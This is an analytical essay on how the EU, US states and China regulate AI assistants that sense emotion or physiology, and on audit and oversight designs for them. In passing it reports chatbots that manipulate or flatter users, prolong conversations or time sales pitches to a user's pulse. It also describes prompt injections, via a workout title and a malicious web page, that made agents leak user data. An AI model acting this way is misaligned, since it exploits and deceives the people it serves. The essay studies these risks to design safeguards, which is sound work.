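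Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects data that can identify a person. It requires companies to get a written release before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Software that maps a face to judge its expression may need a release. The Act doesn't list pulse or skin-conductance readings, even when they reveal a lot about a person.

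Washington's My Health My Data Act is the most broadly worded of the state laws discussed here. It took effect for most companies in March 2024 and covers vital signs, mental health and anything about a person's health that an algorithm infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect more of this data than its service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. The Act would probably cover a chatbot that inferred from someone's late-night messages that they were depressed. But it excludes people acting as employees, whom the European ban is mainly meant to protect.

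Several states have added neural data to their privacy laws. California's version covers information from measuring activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, but not what a company infers from non-neural data. Electrodermal activity (EDA) sensors detect changes in sweat glands, which nerves control, so a lawyer could argue about whether they measure the nervous system or just its effects. Montana's lawmakers anticipated this argument and excluded downstream effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. As a result, laws inspired by fears of mind-reading often don't cover the signals consumer devices collect.

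The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which products are medical devices, and for low-risk ones it looks mainly at the maker's claims. Under its general wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, a product that helps people relax or manage stress can stay outside device regulation. If the maker claims that the same product treats an anxiety disorder, the product becomes a medical device, and the maker may have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and works. This encourages makers to keep their claims vague. Someone who buys a "stress management" chatbot for panic attacks gets a product whose accuracy the FDA hasn't checked.

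### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to disclose that the companion isn't human and to have a plan for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. Neither requires operators to look for distress that a user hasn't expressed. California's law also lets people sue if a violation harms them.

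Unlike the European definition, New York's definition of emotion recognition explicitly includes text, along with voice, video and physiological signals. The state uses this definition to help identify which products count as AI companions, but the law doesn't restrict emotion recognition or require users' permission for it.

California lawmakers have continued to work on crisis rules, and in April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a bill on "crisis interruption pauses" in companion chats. The committee's analysis, *AB 1988* (2026), cites practitioners whose patients appear to have got worse after using companion chatbots, in some cases with delusions or self-harm.

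### China's draft and final rules

China came closest to ordering companies to read emotions. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published draft rules for human-like interactive AI. The draft would have required every provider to be able to recognise a user's state and to assess the user's emotions and dependence on the service. Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. The final text, translated in full in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), omits that wording.

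| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's state | Providers must be able to recognise it, and must assess emotions and dependence | Providers must promptly identify safety risks that users face |
| Extreme emotion | Providers must take necessary measures to intervene | Providers must calm the user and encourage them to seek help |
| Suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact, but no person has to take over |
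| Training on users' data | Any conversation data needs separate consent | Only sensitive personal information in that data needs separate consent |

Many people still read the final measures as requiring platforms to detect emotion. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that platforms must "detect emotional distress", and IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* calls such detection mandatory. In 钟's (2026) article *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, Zheng Qinghua of the Chinese Academy of Engineering listed user-state recognition among the requirements, although the final measures no longer include that phrase.

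In practice they are largely right. A provider can't calm a user whose extreme emotion it hasn't noticed, and the safety assessment it must file covers how it identifies users in extreme situations. But the change of wording matters for sensing, because a provider can try to comply with the final wording by reading what users type, and the measures don't call for a camera, microphone or watch.

The measures also bar providers from flattering users to the point of emotional dependence or using psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A companion that mentions "one more thing" after a goodbye would probably break this rule. Unlike the EU's manipulation bans, the rule applies even without significant harm. Chinese law treats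 health and biometric data as sensitive, so a provider would also need separate consent to use a user's pulse as a training reward.

Enforcement is a weak point. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the top fine, for violations that damage someone's life or health, at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The firm also thinks the measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad. But authorities can order a service to shut down, which is a more serious threat to a large app. 钟 found that some apps, including EVE and MoMood, have already started requiring adults to give their real name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. These details let a provider act in a crisis but also tie a user's most private conversations to their legal identity.

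Some Chinese lawyers want more protection for users. In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), an article in the legal newspaper 法治日报, Cui Jingzi argues that users should have separate controls over the features that strengthen their emotional bond with a chatbot.

### Five products under three legal systems

| Product | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-linked stress chatbot at home | Legal with notice and, normally, explicit consent to use health data; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Mostly legal; Washington requires consent for some uses, and a claim to treat illness brings in the FDA | Covered if it offers ongoing emotional support |
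| The same chatbot from an employer | Usually banned | No general ban | Probably outside the companion rules |
| Tutor that detects boredom by camera | Banned if a school requires it; otherwise legal but high-risk | Illinois may require a written release | Outside the companion rules unless it also offers ongoing emotional support |
| Chatbot that infers sadness from text | Not emotion recognition; GDPR and manipulation bans still apply | Companion laws apply if it sustains a relationship | A companion must respond to extreme emotion; a work assistant is exempt |
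| Car that detects drowsiness | Compulsory in new cars | Largely a matter for carmakers, subject to state biometric laws | Outside the companion rules |

The European ban is most likely to surprise a well-meaning company that offers its staff a chatbot. If a firm provides sensor rings and a stress chatbot, makes both voluntary and never sees a reading, most objections to workplace monitoring no longer apply, but the ban has no exception for voluntary schemes. The firm could argue that the employee is using the product privately, but the Commission's examples offer little support for that argument. It would be safer to offer a chatbot without the ring, or one that tracks only tiredness. In the United States, the same scheme would probably be lawful, because the Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical examinations of employees but allows them in voluntary health programmes.

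In Europe, whether the tutor may read emotions depends on who chose to use it. The Commission allows an adult to use an emotion-reading language app at home, but doesn't allow a school to require its pupils to use the same app. It also treats inferring students' attention or interest as emotion recognition, so relabelling boredom as "low engagement" wouldn't avoid the ban. A tutor that changed the exercise after a run of careless wrong answers would be outside the ban, because answers aren't biometric data. It could still be high-risk under separate rules on AI that assesses students.

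The rules on inferring sadness from text depend heavily on the product's category. The email assistant falls outside the AI Act's emotion rules because it analyzes text, outside the Chinese measures because it is a work tool, and outside the US companion laws because it isn't meant to provide a relationship. If the same model were used to console the same user, the Chinese and US rules could apply. General-purpose chatbots both help with work and console users, sometimes in one conversation, and none of these laws deals well with that.

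### Where a duty to notice meets a ban on looking

European and Chinese law conflict less than they seem to. The EU bans emotion inference at work and in education, settings the Chinese measures mostly exempt, and its ban does not cover typed text. A company could sell the same companion app in both places if the app looked for distress only in users' words. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan of Fudan University (辛, 2026) compares China's draft with the New York and California laws. She argues that American law leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself.

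The sharper conflicts arise within a single country. New York requires operators of AI companions to respond to users' suicidal thoughts, which means the software must detect them. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental states. A person's companion chatbot may therefore have to look for signs that their therapist's software is barred from detecting. Illinois lawmakers wanted trained people to make clinical judgements, but the therapist is also the person best placed to catch the software's mistakes.

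In Europe, the difficult case is a counselling line that an employer provides and an AI answers by voice. The software is always allowed to respond to what a caller says, but if the caller says they are fine and sounds desperate, the law may require it to ignore how they sound. The employer could invoke the safety exception because a life may be at stake. However, the Commission rejects that exception for detecting depression at work, and no court has ruled on how to distinguish the two situations.

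A duty to notice crises also gives companies more reason to fear missing one than raising a false alarm. Under the Chinese measures, a provider that misses a crisis faces fines and closure, but wrongly alerting a user's mother leads at most to a privacy complaint. The requirement that the crisis be clearly evident helps, because it rules out acting on a pulse reading alone. But the final text dropped the draft's requirement that a person take over, which was the check most likely to stop a false alarm before it reached the family.

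A law can both require sensing and limit it, as the EU's rules on drowsy driving do. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include a system that warns drowsy drivers, often by tracking how they steer. The same regulation forbids the system to keep data it doesn't need or share data with third parties, and requires it to delete the data immediately after processing. Lawmakers could be this strict because the system has one purpose and a false alarm is only a needless beep. A companion chatbot that must monitor users for dependence over several weeks can't delete its data immediately, so lawmakers have to decide who may see the record and for how long.

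## What oversight would sensing assistants need?

A car's drowsiness alarm is fairly easy to oversee because it can only beep. A sensing assistant can use a pulse reading to change any sentence it writes, so an outsider can judge the effect only by comparing that sentence with what the assistant would have written without the reading. In a headset experiment by Wei and colleagues, hidden sensing appeared to make a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers then proposed a persistent sign that signals are in use, a mode without sensing, and a log of the signals that reached the model.

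### A sign, an unsensed mode and a log

The sign deals with secrecy. Wei and colleagues want it to appear whenever an assistant has access to physiological data, and to make clear when the data shape a reply. It should show which data are in use rather than the system's guess about the person, so the email writer would see "heart rate in use" and not "you seem stressed". *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends that regulators require a different notice, which tells users they are talking to a machine but would not tell them that it has access to their pulse.

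But a sign can't show what difference the pulse made, and the headset experiment suggests it may not protect people's opinions. People also tend to stop noticing an icon that is always there.

Users have a real choice if they can turn sensing off and keep the rest of the service. Wei and colleagues argue that this control should stay accessible during a conversation. Turning sensing off has to remove the instructions to infer mood as well as the signals, because a model that still has those instructions may guess a mood from the user's words. This is harder with voice, because the audio carries tone along with the words. An assistant can discard tone by transcribing speech first, as ChatGPT's Standard voice mode does, but the conversation may then flow less smoothly.

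A company could still leave sensing on by default, knowing that few people change their settings. Controls over what happens to the data are also less common than an off switch. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that 18 of 22 products let users turn an AI feature on or off, but only 10 of 23 let them refuse personalised advertising and 6 of 30 let them refuse human review.

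The log would provide evidence by recording which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active. For the email writer, an entry might show a heart rate of 96, a usual rate of 68, and an instruction to suggest a pause when the user seems stressed. Software can also use a reading without passing it to the model, for example to decide when to show an offer. The log should cover those decisions too, including when the software checked the pulse and did nothing.

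A log covers only the system that keeps it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a log that misses anything a user uploads by another route. Similarly, if an assistant read a user's pulse from a watch, its log would not show what the watch's maker does with the same data.

Lee and Calvo add a safeguard against wrong readings, which they call contestability. Users should be able to correct or reject an interpretation, and to take a high-risk alert to a professional. Users can contest only the inferences they can see, so this wouldn't help someone whose assistant had softened its tone without telling them.

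### Replaying conversations

An auditor with a good log can change one thing in a conversation, rerun it and compare the replies. *CITECHOICE* (2026) used this method to study how an AI search system chooses which documents to cite. Its software rebuilt the entire conversation, switched off live search and altered one feature, such as the order of two documents. Before calling the model, the software compared the altered transcript with the original and stopped if anything else had changed.

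An auditor who removes a pulse reading from a conversation must also remove its traces, such as an earlier reply that mentions a racing heart, because earlier turns can affect later answers. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) found that removing the earlier turns materially changed 44.7% of answers, even though the last message stayed the same.

| What the auditor changes | What the comparison measures |
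|---|---|
| Nothing | How much replies vary by chance |
| Removes the signals and the instructions | The whole effect of sensing |
| Removes the signals but keeps the instructions | What the data add |
| Swaps in another person's signals | Whether the readings need to be the user's own |
| Replaces a high pulse with the user's normal one | Whether the assistant treats agitated users differently |

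The unchanged replay is essential because a model may answer the same prompt differently. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), an experiment with AI agents playing a social-deduction game, this could happen even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The researchers therefore ran unchanged replays to measure that variation before judging the altered ones.

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 late-night conversations in which the user's pulse was high and replays each one twice, once with the real reading and once with the user's normal reading. If the assistant promotes a paid plan in 90 of the first set and 30 of the second, the high reading has tripled the rate. The gap of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nobody could spot this from one reply, because an ordinary chatbot sometimes promotes a paid plan too.

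*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) applies the same logic to flattery. It removes signs of what a user wants to hear and has a judge grade how much the substance of the reply changes. It then uses statistics across many tests to assess whether the changes could be due to chance. The judge ignores tone and warmth, which an audit of sensing would need to measure.

A difference between replies isn't always harmful. *ConMem* (2026), which compares chatbot replies with and without a stored memory, labels the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. An auditor could grade the effect of sensing the same way, and would probably accept "leave it until morning" but not the sales pitch.

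Replays have to happen soon after the original exchange, or the company has to keep the old model available. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, because hosted models change over time. Replays also can't show how the user would have responded to a different reply.

Deleting the pulse readings from a transcript won't reveal what a model learned in training. If a company has rewarded its model for calming people down, the model may flatter everyone, with or without a pulse reading. To detect this, an auditor would need the training records or an earlier copy of the model for comparison.

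### Giving the model less

Another approach is to limit what the model receives. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a broker, software that controls what an AI agent can learn from a person's wearable data. The user grants an agent access for one purpose, which the agent can't change later. The broker answers each question with the least detail sufficient, up to a limit the user has set. The four levels of detail are a flag showing whether the data met some condition, a comparison with the person's usual range, actual values, and raw samples. A scheduling assistant gets the comparison at most, so it could learn that the email writer's heart rate was "far above usual" but not that it was 96.

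Kodathala and colleagues, of the company Sports Vision AI, tested the broker with nine models and fictional records for ten people. In some tests, they tried to get the agent to reveal more than its role required, for instance by hiding an instruction in the title of a workout. Agents with the full record leaked information in 55% of those runs, while agents using the broker did so in 1 of 300. This is roughly what one would expect, since the broker had withheld the relevant figures.

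Restricting the data didn't make the answers worse in the main test. Accuracy was 97% with the broker and 83% with the full record, although about half the gain disappeared when the researchers excluded runs that hit an output limit and one question that favoured the broker. On questions from an outside benchmark, the broker's latest version scored 40% against the benchmark's own answers, and the full record scored 47%.

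Coarse data protects privacy better than it prevents manipulation, because an advertiser can time an offer knowing only that a reading is "far above usual." A broker that passes on the label "stressed" has already made the least reliable inference, and the label doesn't show the model how weak the evidence was. *VitalAgent* (2026) keeps raw heart recordings out of its language model but notes that the features it passes on may still be sensitive.

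Processing readings on the user's device and deleting them quickly keeps them from outsiders, but the device could still use them in the moment. A company therefore also has to keep the readings out of its advertising and training systems.

Published promises on this can be unclear. OpenAI says it doesn't use connected Apple Health data, or conversations that draw on it, to train its foundation models or target ads, whatever the user's training setting. But in June 2026, OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* allowed it to use conversations that referred to data from connected accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The policy may have been out of date, but a user who read both statements couldn't have known which one applied.

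Companies can also change their promises. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described the feature in January as a dedicated space that kept health conversations isolated. By July, ChatGPT could use connected data in any relevant conversation if the user's settings allowed it. There are good reasons for that change, but it shows why separation needs a legal or technical guarantee as well as a company policy.

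### Keeping enough to audit

A replay needs the full conversation and the readings, which a privacy-minded company would delete. One compromise is to store hashes, short codes that change if the text they came from changes, as the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does by default. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a company hasn't altered a transcript, but can't rebuild the transcript from it. The AskWearables broker encrypts its records with a separate key for each user. Destroying a user's key leaves the chain of hashes intact but makes that user's records unreadable, which protects the user and makes a replay impossible.

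*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more promising design called CORDE. The assistant runs inside protected hardware that even its provider can't look into. Before any user data leaves, the system must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect and the provider can't secretly alter. In a test of AI agents, this made tasks take about 0.5% longer.

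In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a malicious web page tricked an agent into leaking a user's secret. A second agent investigated inside the protected hardware and gave the provider a report that explained the leak without revealing the secret. Replay audits could similarly keep the conversations inside the hardware and release only the totals. But CORDE doesn't count a reply to the user as a disclosure, so its log would omit a sales pitch timed to the user's pulse unless the designers also added the records that Wei and colleagues want.

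The example audit needed only 1,000 conversations, so a large service could keep full logs for a small random sample, delete them after a few weeks, and store hashes for the rest. But a random sample is weak at detecting manipulation aimed at a small group. If an assistant manipulates only the most dependent 2% of users, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of their conversations. Auditors would need extra logs from these users, whose privacy matters most, and should ask for their consent separately.

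### What makers should have to show

An audit can show that a signal changed a reply, but not that the signal meant what the company claimed. To check the meaning, makers should test their products in daily life against what users report feeling. The Dutch study of the Garmin stress score is a good model if users answer before they see the system's estimate. Makers should publish the share of alerts that were correct, how much data was missing, and whether the figures apply from the first day or only after calibration. They should also compare the assistant with and without the sensor.

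Measuring a detector's accuracy for each group takes a lot of data. If about half of its alerts are correct, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 alerts from each group, and more if many come from the same person. A company that wants figures for older users, people with darker skin and people on heart medication would have to recruit them deliberately. Even then, group averages wouldn't guarantee accuracy for any one user.

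Accurate readings don't ensure that people benefit, so trials should measure stress, sleep or regret some weeks later, using sham signals as a control where possible. They should also measure engagement, mainly as a warning sign. If people talk to the assistant for longer but feel no better, it may have become good at keeping them talking.

### The IEEE standards

The most relevant voluntary standards come from the IEEE, an international engineering association. *IEEE 7014-2024* covers "emulated empathy", meaning systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. IEEE (2024) says it provides guidance and actions for developing, deploying and retiring such systems ethically. Its stated aims include protecting users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

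While the standard was still in draft, its working group's chair, Ben Bland, described the main concerns in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*. They included meaningful consent, limits on how companies use the data, and cultural differences in how people express emotion. Bland also wrote that makers are responsible for explaining to anyone affected how a system selects emotional data, models a person's state and acts on the result. Makers could base that explanation on a log and replays.

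A newer document, *IEEE 7014.1-2026*, applies these ideas to general-purpose assistants and companions. IEEE (2026) approved it in February and published it in June. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, about 70 people developed its 29 recommendations. The recommendations cover manipulation, sycophancy, dependency and biometric data. Under them, makers would support their claims with evidence and design for wellbeing instead of time spent in the app.

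Companies don't have to follow either document. In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), members of the working group worried that guidance too open to interpretation "may lack teeth" or serve as ethical whitewashing. The Emotional AI Lab, whose director chaired the group behind the newer document, suggests that regulators and courts could cite that document as evidence of reasonable design. That would give it some force without a new law.

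### Auditors, regulators and a duty of loyalty

Independent auditors have to run the replays. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest online platforms pay for an outside audit every year. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should approve the auditors and choose which conversations they sample.

Regulators could also decide what evidence companies must keep. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests "audit profiles" that would set a minimum for each sector, and calls for experiments to test whether the prospect of an audit changes how companies behave. The United States currently has little oversight of any kind. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* reported that when OpenAI launched its health feature, Andrew Crawford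 of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, stressed the lack of regulatory oversight of how companies use health data.

Audits of samples will miss rare disasters, so oversight would also need incident reporting. US makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. Makers of sensing assistants could do the same for missed crises, harmful false alerts and leaks of mood data. From July 2027, California will require companion-chatbot operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but a count of referrals doesn't show how many were mistaken. Incident reporting also depends on someone noticing the harm, and people rarely notice when they are being manipulated.

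A duty of loyalty would cover uses that nobody thought to prohibit. Doctors and lawyers learn their clients' secrets and may not use them against those clients. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that some technology companies should have similar obligations as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty in privacy law. Under such a duty, a company that knew the email writer was agitated couldn't use that knowledge to sell them something against their interests, even if the writer had accepted terms that permitted it.

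Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a business built on advertising can't serve both shareholders and users. The objection is serious for a duty that covers a company's whole business, but less so for one that covers only sensed data, because a company can earn money from advertising without using anyone's pulse. The duty would still be vague at first, and courts would have to decide whether nudging a tired user to take a walk is loyal. Replay results could help show whether a company had broken the duty.

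### Cost, innovation and weak enforcement

Small companies may not be able to afford all this. Logging looks cheap, judging by the small delay in CORDE, though protected hardware adds costs that the delay doesn't reflect. An audit of 1,000 conversations takes only a few thousand model calls. Trials with hundreds of people are expensive, so it makes sense to require them only for uses that could seriously hurt someone.

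Strict rules could also keep useful products off the market, such as an anxiety alert for autistic children that will never sell in large numbers. Regulators could allow a limited release while the maker collects evidence. For ordinary stress products, validation may help good companies more than it hinders them, since buyers currently can't tell an accurate detector from a poor one.

Weak enforcement is the hardest problem. A company can falsify its logs, though protected hardware makes this much harder. Anyone can connect a watch to an open model at home, but someone experimenting on their own pulse needs little oversight. A foreign app with no local office could ignore these rules entirely. App stores and watch makers could cut off its access to health data, but this would give a few large companies, some of which sell assistants themselves, power over their competitors.

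The table sets out a proposal based on these arguments, not an existing law or standard. Every use would also need a visible sign that sensing is on, a mode without sensing, a log, and short data retention. The data would have to stay separate from advertising, and out of training unless the user separately agrees.

| Use of the sensed state | Stakes | Minimum additional safeguards |
|---|---|---|
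| Adjusting tone | Low, if the content stays the same | Occasional replays to check that only the tone changes |
| Timing of help | Low to moderate | A cap on unprompted messages; a trial against random timing before the maker claims a benefit |
| Health advice | High | Validation in daily life, with results by group; cautious wording; a way to correct readings; a route to a professional |
| Persuasion | High | No use of signals for sales, politics or prolonging a conversation; for goals the user has chosen, such as quitting smoking, each message names the signal behind it; regular independent replays |
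| Third-party alerts | Very high | A contact the user chose in advance; evidence beyond the sensor; a question to the user first; human review; reports of missed crises and false alerts |
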